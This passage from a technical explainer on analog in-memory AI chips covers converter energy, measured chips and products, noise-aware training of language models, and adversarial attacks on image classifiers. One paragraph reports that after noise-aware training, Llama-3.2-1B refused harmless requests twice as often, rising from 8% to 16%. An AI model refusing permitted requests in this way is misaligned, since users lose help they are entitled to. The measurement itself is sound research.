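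The fourfold rule also overstates the energy use of converters with few bits, because thermal noise usually dominates only above about ten bits. Below that, according to Rojkov and colleagues, each additional bit generally doubles the energy. In their model of the converter type most common in these chips, energy rises even more slowly at low resolution, by a factor of 1.4 from six bits to eight, compared with 8.6 from ten bits to twelve.

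### Why converters can consume the saving

Chip designers measure efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) and count each MAC as two operations. One TOPS/W corresponds to one picojoule per operation. According to *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), a digital 8-bit MAC unit in a 28-nanometre process reached 5 TOPS/W, and an analog design in a similar process reached the equivalent of 128 TOPS/W. That is 400 femtojoules per MAC for the digital unit and about 16 for the analog design.

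How much of this 25-fold advantage a chip keeps depends largely on how many MACs share each conversion. If a conversion takes 2 picojoules, it adds 7.8 femtojoules to each MAC in a column of 256 cells and 125 femtojoules in a column of 16. If the chip also splits each weight into four slices and sends each activation one bit at a time, every result needs 32 conversions instead of one. Even with 256 cells per column, the conversions then take 250 femtojoules per MAC, more than half the energy of the digital unit.

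The flash designs simulated by Xiao and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Their best design had paired cells, no slicing and 1,152 rows, and it combined the input bits in analog form before a single conversion. It used 8.4 femtojoules per operation and lost about 2 points of accuracy. A second design, with an added constant, two-bit slices and 72 rows, used 902 femtojoules per operation and lost more than 20 points. The second design was closer to digital practice, since its converters had enough levels to distinguish almost every possible total.

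ADCs use up to 60% of the energy in manufactured chips, as Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025) report in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*. In ISAAC, an influential crossbar design, converters and other supporting circuits use about half of each tile's energy, and the ADCs are the largest single item, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026).

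The obvious remedy is to use fewer bits per conversion. A dot product with many terms has a huge theoretical range, but its actual values cluster near zero because positive and negative products mostly cancel. Gonugondla and colleagues showed that clipping at four standard deviations is best for totals with a bell-shaped distribution. In their example with 7-bit weights and activations, this clipping made 8 bits enough, whereas covering every possible total would have required 16 to 20. In ResNet50 with paired cells, Xiao and colleagues set the range to include 99.98% of the observed totals and got high accuracy with 7 bits, although an exact result would have needed about 26.

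Kavishwar and Shanbhag saved a further three bits in a simulated circuit with one-bit weights and inputs. The circuit's correct totals are whole numbers, so the two researchers lined up the converter's levels with the most likely ones.

Outliers make the problem worse because analog hardware usually brings floating-point numbers to a common scale before adding them. A few large activations then force the converter to cover a wide range, even though most of the signal is small. Rojkov and colleagues propose a cell that scales each product separately, though they have not yet built a chip that uses it. In their energy model, the cell reduces the required converter precision by at least 1.5 bits, and by more than six bits for the outlier-heavy data of language models.

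Even if the converters used no energy, other parts of the accelerator still would. In a simulation of a complete accelerator running a small image network, buffers and wiring dominated energy use, according to *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026).

### Measured chips

IBM's chip has 64 crossbars of 256 × 256 weights, or about 4.2 million weights. Each weight uses four phase-change devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones. Every crossbar has 256 ADCs, so all its outputs are ready at the same time. Digital circuits beside each crossbar apply corrections and activation functions.

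The chip has a fast mode and a precise mode. The fast mode handles positive and negative values together, which causes errors because phase-change cells conduct slightly differently depending on the direction of the current. The precise mode avoids these errors by measuring the four combinations of positive and negative weights and inputs separately, which takes about four times as long. The chip reaches 9.76 TOPS/W in the fast mode and 2.48 TOPS/W in the precise mode. All of the published accuracy results come from the precise mode, so the lower efficiency applies to them.

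In that mode, a nine-layer network that Le Gallo and colleagues had trained with simulated noise classified 92.81% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 93.67% in software. The chip's matrix products were about as accurate as those of a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights. A simulation that included only the weight errors and 8-bit rounding came close to the measured accuracy, so the other analog errors apparently mattered little for this network. In a second test, the chip wrote captions for photographs. Some differed from the software's, but the average quality was almost the same.

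These efficiency figures cover only the matrix multiplication. For one layer of the image network, with about 450,000 weights, the chip used 1.51 microjoules in total, an efficiency of 0.6 TOPS/W. About a third of this energy went into the matrix product, and the rest went mainly into digital processing and moving partial results between crossbars. The total excludes the transfer of activations between layers, which the test setup handled outside the chip.

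Le Gallo and colleagues compare their chip with five others in a table. "Analog" in the table means a conductance represents the whole weight, while a number means the chip stores the weight as separate bits.

| Memory | Process | Input / weight bits | Weights on chip | CIFAR-10 accuracy | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change (IBM, precise mode) | 14 nm | 8 / analog | 4.2 million | 92.8% | 2.48 |
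| Phase-change | 40 nm | 8 / 8 | 0.4 million | 91.9% | 20.5 |
| Resistive | 130 nm | 4 / analog | 1.6 million | 85.7% | 16 |
| Resistive | 22 nm | 8 / 8 | 0.5 million | 92.0% | 15.6 |
| Flash | 40 nm | 8 / analog | 80 million | – | 5.2 |
| SRAM with capacitors | 16 nm | 4 / 4 | 1.2 million | 91.5% | 121 |

The capacitor chip is by far the most efficient, partly because it uses only 4-bit numbers. An 8-bit product takes about four times as much work as a 4-bit one, which would reduce the chip's efficiency to about 30 TOPS/W. It would still lead, and it has no programming noise. However, its cells are large, so it has to load the weights of bigger networks from outside the chip, and it loses its stored weights when the power goes off. For a language model, where reading the weights takes most of the energy, loading them from outside could cancel much of the efficiency advantage.

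Resistive memory (RRAM) changes its conductance when a voltage forms or dissolves a conducting path through an insulator. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* notes that researchers have produced single devices with 2,048 distinguishable levels. That is 11 bits for one carefully programmed cell, but it doesn't guarantee 11-bit sums from a large array.

Flash memory stores weights as trapped charge and holds the most weights per chip of any design in the table. In the cells that Xiao and colleagues measured, the programming error was about 6% of the current at low currents. The error shrinks with the weight, which suits paired cells.

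Photonic designs compute with light instead of currents. In one type, two beams carry a weight and an activation, and a detector produces a signal proportional to their product. The main limit is shot noise. Light arrives as separate photons, and when the average count is n, a single count is typically off by √n, so the relative error is 1/√n. Each extra bit of precision halves the error and therefore takes four times as much light, just as it takes four times as much energy when thermal noise is the limit.

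In the simulations of *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021), image models needed 25 to 72 attojoules of light per MAC, or about 200 to 560 photons, to stay within 2% of their normal accuracy. Giving more light only to the channels that need it reduced the range to 3 to 18 attojoules. IBM's chip uses about 800,000 attojoules per MAC in its precise mode, but the two figures are not comparable because the optical figure is simulated and excludes losses in the laser, the modulation circuits, and the converters.

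### Products and tape-outs in 2026

Three companies illustrate the current state of commercial analog chips. Most of their published figures are ratings or targets, and independent measurements are lacking.

EnCharge, a company that grew out of research at Princeton, uses capacitors. It announced its EN100 accelerator in May 2025 and rates it at more than 200 TOPS for about 8.25 watts. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, calculates that this is about 24 TOPS/W, while EnCharge's chief executive, Naveen Verma, cites 150 TOPS/W for matrix multiplication in published chips. If both figures applied to the EN100 at the same precision, matrix multiplication would account for about 16% of its power. A large model's weights are stored in separate memory on the card, which delivers 68 gigabytes per second. Peddie estimates that this limits a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights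 to about ten tokens per second, however fast the analog part is. As of November 2026, EnCharge had announced no shipments and published no prices or benchmarks.

In October 2026 TetraMem, which uses resistive memory, announced that it had sent the finished design of its 12-nanometre MLX300 chip to be manufactured. TetraMem is aiming for 50 to 80 TOPS/W, as Peddie (2026) reports in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*. An earlier 22-nanometre chip, the MLX200, has already passed tests in silicon. The MLX300 can hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights, enough for audio, vision and small language models. Storing a model with 8 billion weights would take 125 of these chips.

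Mythic uses flash memory, and the flash chip in the table is one of its earlier designs. In an interview for *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, described matrix multiplication as 95% of the problem and said the company had turned to Videantis, a designer of digital processors, for the remaining 5%. The companies describe a potential 100-fold gain in efficiency over graphics processors. If the remaining 5% of the work also takes 5% of the energy, then even matrix multiplication that used no energy would give only a 20-fold gain. A 100-fold gain would also require the digital part to become at least five times as efficient.

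### Solving equations instead of multiplying

A crossbar normally takes a matrix A and a vector x and returns Ax. The AX100, a chip from the Chinese company Anatrix, instead takes A and a result b and finds the x for which Ax = b. It represents the equation as a circuit, which settles into a state that corresponds to the solution. According to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026), the AX100 completed its tape-out in October 2026 and solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds in the company's tests. Possible uses include wireless signal processing, robot control and training AI models. Running a trained network mostly requires multiplication, so the result is little evidence of how well analog chips would run one.

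Equation solvers can reach high precision with inaccurate analog circuits because errors in a solution are easy to detect. The standard method is iterative refinement. Suppose the equation is 4x = 10 and the circuit multiplies by 0.26 instead of 0.25, an error of 4%. Its first answer is 2.6. An accurate multiplication gives 4 × 2.6 = 10.4, which is 0.4 too high, so the same circuit solves 4x = −0.4 and returns a correction of −0.104. The new answer is 2.496, and another round gives 2.50016. Each round makes the error in the answer 25 times smaller.

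The method works only if the multiplication used for checking is accurate. A neural network chip cannot benefit from the method, because checking a matrix product accurately means computing it digitally, which is the work the analog circuit was supposed to replace.

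## Training networks to tolerate analog noise

A neural network chip cannot easily check its own matrix products, so the network has to give good answers despite errors in them. Hardware-aware training helps the network tolerate these errors by simulating them during training. An image classifier trained this way lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when run on IBM's 64-core chip. For language models, most of the evidence still comes from simulation.

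### The training loop

Hardware-aware training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a new random error for every weight.
2. Run a batch of examples through the network with the errors added, and round and clip the activations as the chip's converters would.
3. Calculate the loss and its gradient.
4. Use the gradient to update a clean, full-precision copy of the weights.
5. Discard the errors and start again with the next batch.

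Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, use this rule for the errors in a column of weights W:

W_noisy = W + γ · max|W| · τ,

where τ is a fresh Gaussian random number for each weight, with a standard deviation of 1. If γ is 0.02 and the largest weight in the column is 0.5, every weight receives an error of about 0.01. The error depends on the largest weight because the chip stores that weight as its highest conductance and scales the others to match.

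The errors must not stay in the clean copy of the weights. If they did, errors of about 0.01 per step would add up over 10,000 steps to a random change of about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 in each weight, twice the size of the largest weight.

Because the errors differ at every step, training minimizes the average loss over many noisy versions of the network. For small errors with standard deviation s, this average is the ordinary loss plus ½s² tr(H), where H is the matrix of curvatures introduced earlier. Training can reduce the extra term by moving to a flatter region of the loss. On analog hardware, training can also reduce s by shrinking the largest weights relative to the rest.

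Spreading weight evenly across inputs also helps the ten-input neuron used earlier to explain weight clipping. If γ is 0.02, the neuron's sum is typically off by 0.02 × √10 = 0.063 with one weight of 1 and nine of 0, but by only 0.0063 with ten weights of 0.1.

### Gradients through a staircase

In step 3, a converter's rounding causes the same problem as an approximate multiplier, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator solves this by rounding in the forward pass and treating the slope of the rounding as 1 in the backward pass.

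For example, suppose the hardware rounds weights to multiples of 0.1 and the clean copy of one weight is 0.43. The forward pass uses 0.4. If a larger weight would reduce the loss, the estimator produces a nonzero gradient, and the update raises the clean copy to 0.44. The forward pass still uses 0.4, but after two more such updates the clean copy reaches 0.46, which the hardware rounds to 0.5. Training with the rounding function's true slope, which is zero here, would have left the clean copy at 0.43.

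The same method works for any error that a computer can simulate, including a table of errors measured on a real chip, because it doesn't require differentiating the error model. Designers can also use it to retrain a network with an approximate multiplier, computing gradients as if the multiplier were exact. The resulting gradient is inexact, so if the ideal weight is 0.45, for instance, the clean copy may hover around that value while the hardware value keeps switching between 0.4 and 0.5.

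How well this works seems to depend on details of the training. Büchel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which simple straight-through training, with one fixed converter range for all layers, raised a language model's perplexity by more than 400. In Büchel and colleagues' own tests with the same restriction, models lost only 0.2 to 0.5 points of average accuracy. The team kept the input ranges very wide for the first 500 steps, at 15 to 18 standard deviations of the activations, and then let them tighten. Clipping the activations from the start prevented the models from learning properly.

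### When the simulated noise is wrong

No simulation matches every chip, because programming noise differs between chips, and drift and temperature change the errors after training. A network can also overfit to one error pattern, as happened to the networks trained on a single map of faulty memory cells.

The effectiveness of noisy training depends heavily on the amount of noise. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (Wang et al., 2025) tested image classifiers on simulated hardware whose noise changed over time. Conventional training, which uses a constant noise level, gave robustness scores of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 32.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Training that simulated the changes in noise raised the scores to 97.6% and 99.7%. These scores measure robustness to the changing noise, not classification accuracy.

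The exact shape of the noise can matter much less. In IBM's phase-change chip, the error has a constant part and a part that grows with the weight. Büchel and colleagues trained one version of a language model with both parts and another with only the constant part, then tested both versions with noise modeled on the chip. Their average scores were 65.95% and 65.96%. The constant part affects small weights most because it is large relative to them, and the large weights were apparently robust enough already.

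Training with more noise makes a network less sensitive to errors but also lowers its accuracy on exact hardware. For the two language models in the study, the best compromise was γ between 0.02 and 0.03.

### Analog Foundation Models

Büchel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, adapted two language models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. They assumed a chip that performs its weight multiplications in analog, with 8-bit inputs and outputs, and does everything else, including the attention calculations, digitally in 16 bits.

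The first difficulty was getting training data, because developers rarely publish the text they trained a model on, and training on other text can make the model imitate that text and lose abilities it had. Büchel and colleagues therefore generated training text from each original model, 20 billion tokens in all, by repeatedly sampling the next token from the model's predicted probabilities. This is less than 1% of the amount used for the original training.

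They then trained a noisy copy of the model by distillation. At each position in the text, the copy learns to reproduce the probabilities that the original model gives to every possible next token, despite the simulated errors. In a test using a billion tokens of public web text, the average score was 67.0% with distillation and 58.9% with ordinary next-token training. The source of the text mattered less than the training method. A billion tokens of text written by the model itself gave 67.4%, compared with 66.8% for the web text.

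After each update, the training also clipped every column of weights to within a few standard deviations of its typical size. Without unusually large weights, the chip can store the others at higher conductances, where the noise is smaller relative to the signal. In Llama-3.2-1B, the full training raised the average signal-to-noise ratio of the weights from 11.7 to 14.5 decibels, roughly halving the noise energy for the same signal.

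Clipping contributed more than noise injection because it made better use of the conductance range. Training Phi-3-mini with clipping and converter rounding, but no noise, raised its score on noisy hardware by 2.5 points over the original model. Adding noise to the training raised it by another 0.5 points.

All the results are simulated. The noise follows a curve fitted to programming errors measured on IBM's 64-core chip, with two devices per weight. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and each noisy score is the mean over ten random sets of programming errors. LLM-QAT trains a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. SpinQuant rotates the activations to spread out outliers and rounds the weights to 4 bits after training. Both use 8-bit activations.

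| Version | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit, no noise | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| Original, with noise | 62.0% | 35.7% |
| Analog foundation model, no noise | 68.4% | 43.2% |
| Analog foundation model, with noise | 66.2% | 40.9% |
| LLM-QAT, no noise | 65.7% | 40.2% |
| LLM-QAT, with noise | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| SpinQuant, fixed activation scale, no noise | 63.3% | 25.3% |
| SpinQuant, scale recomputed for each token, no noise | 67.6% | 42.4% |
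| SpinQuant, scale recomputed for each token, with noise | 43.7% | 33.0% |

With noise, the analog foundation models scored slightly higher than LLM-QAT did without it. They were 1.3 to 1.5 points behind the better version of SpinQuant, which needs extra hardware to recompute its scales. An analog chip running these models would therefore be roughly as accurate as a digital chip with 4-bit weights, but would not match the best 4-bit method.

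Average scores are 3.8 points below the original model for Phi-3-mini and 4.6 points below for Llama-3.2-1B. These gaps understate the loss because several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, on which guessing earns points. Büchel and colleagues list chance levels that average about 24%. Phi-3-mini loses 8% of its score above that level, and Llama-3.2-1B loses 21%.

Scores fell most in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original Phi-3-mini scored 79.9% without noise and 58.5% with it, and the analog version reached 71.4%. The original Llama-3.2-1B scored 45.8% without noise and 22.6% with it, and its analog version reached 30.8%, still a third below the original's noise-free score.

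Training also made accuracy more consistent from chip to chip. Each random set of errors represents a separately programmed chip, and the standard deviation of GSM8K scores across these sets was 8.1 points for the original Phi-3-mini and 1.0 for the analog version. A manufacturer could therefore quote a fairly dependable accuracy figure for chips running the analog version, while two chips running the original might differ by 10 points or more.

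Noise also reduced the share of harmful requests that the original Phi-3-mini refused, from 82% on exact hardware to 73%. The analog version's rate fell only from 81.5% to 80.7%. In Llama-3.2-1B, noise did not reduce refusals of harmful requests, but the training made the model more cautious in general, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 16%. A chip maker who tests only knowledge and reasoning could miss these changes in refusals.

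The models coped fairly well with noise that differed from the training noise. When Büchel and colleagues doubled the programming errors, the analog Phi-3-mini beat LLM-QAT by 20.6 points. Drift was a more serious problem. In a separate simulation with drift and read noise, the analog model's score on a set of science questions fell from 83.4% one minute after programming to 68.6% after a year, while the original model's score fell from 82.4% to 58.9%. Training slowed the decline, but a chip in use for years would probably need its weights rewritten periodically.

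### Attention caches

Büchel and colleagues kept the attention calculations digital, but designers would like to make them analog too, because their share of the work grows as a conversation gets longer. For each token, an attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, in the attention cache, or KV cache. When the model produces a new token, it compares a query vector with all the stored keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values.

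The cache is harder to protect than the model's weights. A chip writes the weights once and can measure and correct them over a long period, but it writes each cache entry during a conversation and uses it immediately. In *Selective KV Cache Protection*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated analog cache storage for nine language models, using a noise model fitted to measurements from hundreds of chips. With the whole cache in analog memory, average perplexity rose from 11.1 to 33.9. It rose most in small models, going from 15.4 to 100.8 in Llama-3.2-1B but only from 16.1 to 17.3 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

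The damage came mainly from errors in the first and the most recent tokens. Attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and models learn to put the surplus on the first token. If noise changes that token's key, the surplus moves to other tokens and disturbs every later token. Recent tokens matter because they carry the immediate context, such as the first half of the current sentence. Tokens in the middle each receive little attention, so errors in them have almost no effect. Rahman and Qian (2026) also found in *Attention Under Attack* that analog noise scatters attention, and that it does more damage in a transformer's higher layers.

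Feng, Zhou and colleagues therefore propose keeping the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory. This reduced average perplexity to 12.0. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose perplexity was 10.64 without noise, both groups were necessary:

| Tokens kept in digital memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 12.61 |
| Most recent only | 11.72 |
| First only | 11.48 |
| First and most recent | 10.67 |

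The number of protected tokens stays the same however long the conversation is. The researchers estimate from their design that protection adds 3% to the energy and 4% to the time of an unprotected analog cache. They have not built the complete accelerator or run these models on their chips. Their scheme also does not reduce the errors that arise when the analog weights first produce the keys and values.

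### Experts and shared layers

Mixture-of-experts models are attractive for analog chips because their many weights can stay in place, but their size means that retraining them takes a lot of computation. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* proposes leaving the weights unchanged and computing the parts most sensitive to noise digitally.

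The layers that every token passes through are the most sensitive to noise. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, the attention layers hold 3.9% of the weights. Putting only these layers in simulated analog memory reduced accuracy more than putting seven-eighths of the experts there, even though those experts hold 81.5% of the weights. Errors in an expert do less damage because they affect only the tokens sent to it.

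Converter errors showed a similar pattern. In the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE, 8-bit converters lowered accuracy by 0.25 points when only the experts used them, and by 6.2 points when the shared layers used them too.

Experts also differ in their sensitivity to noise, and the length of a neuron's weight vector is a simple guide to this. The method takes the longest vector in each of an expert's weight matrices and ranks experts by the product of those lengths. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that experts that handle frequent tokens develop longer vectors. Their larger weights receive larger programming errors. In the simulations, computing the top eighth of the experts digitally recovered at least a third of the lost accuracy, and computing the top quarter recovered half. This ranking worked better than choosing the most frequently used experts, and it requires no test data.

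### Low-rank adapters

Another way to avoid full retraining is to leave the large weight matrices fixed and train a small correction. A low-rank adapter replaces a matrix W with

W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, train low-rank adapters under simulated hardware noise while the original weights stay on the analog chip. A new task then needs only new adapters, so the chip doesn't have to rewrite its weights. According to the project's web page, *AHWA-LoRA for Analog In-Memory Computing*, the adapters make up 0.52% of the parameters, add 4% to the running time and improve GSM8K scores by up to 32.8%.

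An adapter this small cannot correct millions of independent errors individually, so it has to compensate for their combined effect on the layer's output. An experiment by Büchel and colleagues also suggests that robustness added late is less complete. They applied hardware-aware training to RoBERTa, an older language model, and tested it with simulated noise on eight language tasks. The average score was 83.3% when they used the method only while adapting the model to each task, and 85.2% when they also used it during earlier, general training. The original model scored 86.0% without noise. The gap between the two noise-trained versions was largest on tasks with few training examples. The researchers updated the full model in both cases, so the experiment doesn't test adapters directly.

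*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) goes further and trains the adapters on analog devices too. This creates a new difficulty because a device has a limited number of conductance levels, and most training updates are smaller than the step between two of them. The method accumulates small updates until they add up to a full step, then writes them to the device. It also reshapes the inputs to reduce errors in the matrix products. In noisy analog settings, the method improved the predictions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B on text not used in training.

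### Errors that accumulate in generated text

Most language models write one token at a time and base each new token on all the earlier ones. If noise changes a token, the model continues from the wrong text. If noise causes a serious mistake in one token out of a thousand, a single-token multiple-choice answer is almost always unaffected, but a 500-token solution to a mathematics problem has a 39% chance of containing at least one mistake. This probably explains much of the difference in the original Phi-3-mini's results, where the same noise lowered the score by 6 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test and by 21 on GSM8K.

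Diffusion language models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens they are most confident about. Uncertain positions stay masked until more of the surrounding text is filled in. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether this process makes the models more tolerant of analog noise.

The largest comparison is a simulation on ordinary graphics processors. It gives each weight a random error that is proportional to the weight's size and stays fixed throughout the test, as programming noise does. The simulation tested two diffusion models (LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B) and two conventional ones (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on eight benchmarks. Without noise, the conventional models scored higher. They lost this lead with errors of 10% in each weight, and at 30% the diffusion models were ahead on every benchmark,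 by 20 to 45 points.

Further simulations examined the reason for this tolerance. Drawing new errors in every round gave no consistent advantage over keeping the same ones, which suggests that repeated rounds don't help by averaging out the noise. The timing of decisions mattered more. When the researchers forced a small diffusion model to fix a token in the first round, 84% of what followed differed from the reference, compared with 27% when they waited until round 8. They regard late decisions as one cause of the tolerance, though not necessarily the only one.

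Feng, Ye and colleagues also ran models partly on a cluster of 16 analog flash chips, which computed the matrix products of the attention and feed-forward layers. Digital hardware did the rest. The effective noise was 15% of each weight. The last column of the table gives the highest noise level at which a model stayed within 2% of its digital result. They call these limits provisional.

| Model | Measure | Digital | With analog chips | Noise limit |
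|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 45 million parameters | Loss | 3.412 | 3.451 | 19% |
| Diffusion, 45 million | Loss | 3.465 | 3.494 | 27% |
| Conventional, 125 million | Loss | 3.183 | 3.207 | 28% |
| Diffusion, 125 million | Loss | 3.236 | 3.242 | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B (conventional) | GSM8K accuracy | 74.8% | 51.2% | 3% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | GSM8K accuracy | 70.2% | 62.8% | 9% |

The diffusion models thus tolerated 1.4, 2.1 and 3 times as much noise as their conventional counterparts. The accuracy figures at 15% noise are stronger evidence than these ratios, because the published chip results are all at that noise level and the limits at other levels presumably depend on the fitted noise model. The ratios of 1.4 and 2.1 come from small models with matched training. The factor of 3 comes from the least controlled comparison, because Llama-3-8B and LLaDA-8B had different training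 and received different prompts.

Diffusion models can also trade energy for robustness. LLaDA-8B lost 40% of its digital score on the chips with 64 rounds, but 4% with 512. The extra rounds raised the energy per answer from 0.41 to 3.15 joules and the time from 0.7 to 5.6 seconds. None of the 8-billion-parameter models in these tests had gone through hardware-aware training, which might narrow the gap between the two types.

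### What the tolerance costs

Training the analog version of Phi-3-mini took 96 older Nvidia V100 graphics processors about 230 hours, or 22,000 processor-hours. The simulated errors make each matrix product about three times slower to compute, and the model needs more steps to learn. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would take around 400,000 processor-hours, and the developer would have to repeat the work for each new model.

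The energy saved in use can eventually offset the energy used for this training. A V100 draws up to 300 watts, so the training used up to 24 billion joules. In a simulation by Büchel and colleagues, an analog accelerator running Phi-3-mini produced about 200 tokens per joule, 3.6 times as many as an idealized graphics processor running at full capacity. That saves about 0.013 joules per token, so the accelerator would have to produce about 1.8 trillion tokens to offset the training energy. Real graphics processors rarely come close to full capacity, so the actual number would be lower. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) presents one of several recent attempts to avoid retraining.

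Each chip also needs its own calibration. The manufacturer measures every column and stores a scale and an offset to correct that column's systematic errors. Calibration cannot remove read noise or the random error left in each weight, and drift makes the stored corrections outdated. Training a network on one chip's measured errors would compensate for more of them, but the manufacturer would have to train a separate network for every chip it sells.

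Digital circuits for the sensitive parts use energy with every token. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* gives estimates for OLMoE, with accuracy averaged over eight benchmarks:

| Digital part | Share of weights | Accuracy, normal noise | Accuracy, 2.5 times the noise | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.1% | 49.7% | 23,949 |
| Shared layers | 5.4% | 62.0% | 56.7% | 124 |
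| Shared layers and an eighth of the experts | 17.0% | 62.4% | 58.6% | 62 |
| Shared layers and a quarter of the experts | 28.7% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 36 |
| Everything | 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 11 |

At the normal noise level, making the shared layers digital gains one point of accuracy but cuts tokens per joule by a factor of almost 200. However, the fully analog figure of 23,949 tokens per joule is very optimistic. OLMoE uses about 1.3 billion weights per token, so reaching that figure would require around 60 TOPS/W for the whole model, while IBM's chip reached at most 9.8 TOPS/W for matrix products alone.

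Energy per token is a more useful comparison. The fully digital version uses 95 millijoules and the version with digital shared layers uses 8, so the hybrid still saves more than 90%. In these estimates, the digital part uses nearly all of the hybrid's energy, and a design that keeps 17% or 29% of the weights digital uses about the same share of the fully digital energy.

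## Whether hardware noise protects against adversarial inputs

Designers usually accept hardware errors to save energy. Since about 2020, several research groups have argued that these errors can also protect against adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the network answer wrongly. Inexact hardware does stop many attacks prepared on a copy of the network that computes exactly, but it protects much less when the attacker takes the hardware into account.

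### What the attacker does and knows

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by ε, its budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. With a budget of 8/255, a colour value of 100 on the usual 0–255 scale becomes 92 or 108, which people hardly notice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient before each one, and keeps the total change within the budget.

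Other attacks need no gradients. The Square attack makes random changes to patches of the image and keeps those that raise the loss. The OnePixel attack searches for a few pixels to change so that the model's answer changes. Some attacks use only the final label and look for the smallest change to the image that flips it.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with an exact copy of the network can calculate gradients on an ordinary computer but learns nothing about the errors of the device that runs it. An attacker with query access can send inputs to the device and use its outputs to guide a search for adversarial inputs, or to train a substitute network and attack that. An attacker with a model of the hardware can simulate typical errors, but not the programming noise of a particular chip. An attacker who has the chip can run any input on it and perhaps measure signals inside.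 Researchers call an attack adaptive if it takes the defence into account.

### Why a prepared attack can fail

Suppose the correct label of a picture leads the runner-up by 3 points, and an attack on the exact network stops as soon as the label changes, with the correct label 0.1 points behind. If the hardware adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to this gap, the correct label regains the lead 42% of the time. The same error almost never changes the answer for the original picture, whose lead is six standard deviations. Hardware errors can therefore undo many attacks with little loss of accuracy, because ordinary pictures tend to lie much further from the decision boundary than adversarial ones.

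The attacker can respond by changing the picture more. If the attack continues until the correct label is 1.5 points behind, hardware noise restores that label in only about one in 740 runs. If the correct label's lead shrinks in proportion to the change in the picture, this requires a change about 45% larger.

Fresh noise can also help an attacker who is allowed to try again. If an attack succeeds only once in 44 runs, as in the earlier example of a noisy chip, submitting the same picture 100 times gives a 90% chance of at least one wrong answer. Taking a majority vote over many runs would prevent this, but it would also remove most of the noise that was supposed to hinder the attack.

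### Two opposite results for approximate multipliers

Guesmi and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive Approximation*, proposed an approximate multiplier as a defence. They built it from a simplified full adder. An exact full adder takes two bits A and B and a carry C from the previous column, and returns a sum bit and a new carry. Their version ignores C and copies the other two inputs:

sum = B, carry = A.

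The carry bit counts double, so the output equals 2A + B instead of A + B + C, an error of A − C. The adder is correct for four of the eight possible inputs, 1 too high for two and 1 too low for two.

The researchers used these adders to multiply the fractions of 32-bit floating-point numbers and kept the exponents exact. In 100 million multiplications of random numbers between −1 and 1, 96% of the products were too large in magnitude, and the mean relative error was 33%. The multiplier used about half the energy of an exact one. Substituting it for the exact multipliers in the convolutional layers, without retraining, lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 97.7% for LeNet-5 on handwritten digits and from 81% to 80% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The loss was probably small because much of the error scales all the products up together, which barely changes the order of the final scores.

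The table shows how often adversarial images that fooled the exact network also fooled the approximate one. In the last column, the attacker queried the approximate network, trained a substitute on its outputs and attacked the substitute.

| Attack | Information used | LeNet-5, from exact copy | AlexNet, from exact copy | LeNet-5, from substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient | 12% | 38% | 22% |
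| PGD | Many gradients | 28% | 31% | 0% |
| JSMA | Gradients, few pixels changed | 9% | 32% | 13% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradients, smallest change | 1% | 17% | 0% |
| DeepFool | Gradients, smallest change | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| Local search | Scores | 18% | 36% | 26% |
| Boundary attack | Final label | 17% | 37% | 27% |
| HopSkipJump | Final label | 2% | 12% | 0% |

On average, 87% of the attacks built on an exact copy failed on LeNet-5 and 70% failed on AlexNet. Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump, which are good at finding very small changes, failed most often. This fits the example of the 3-point lead, since their images lie only just beyond the boundary.

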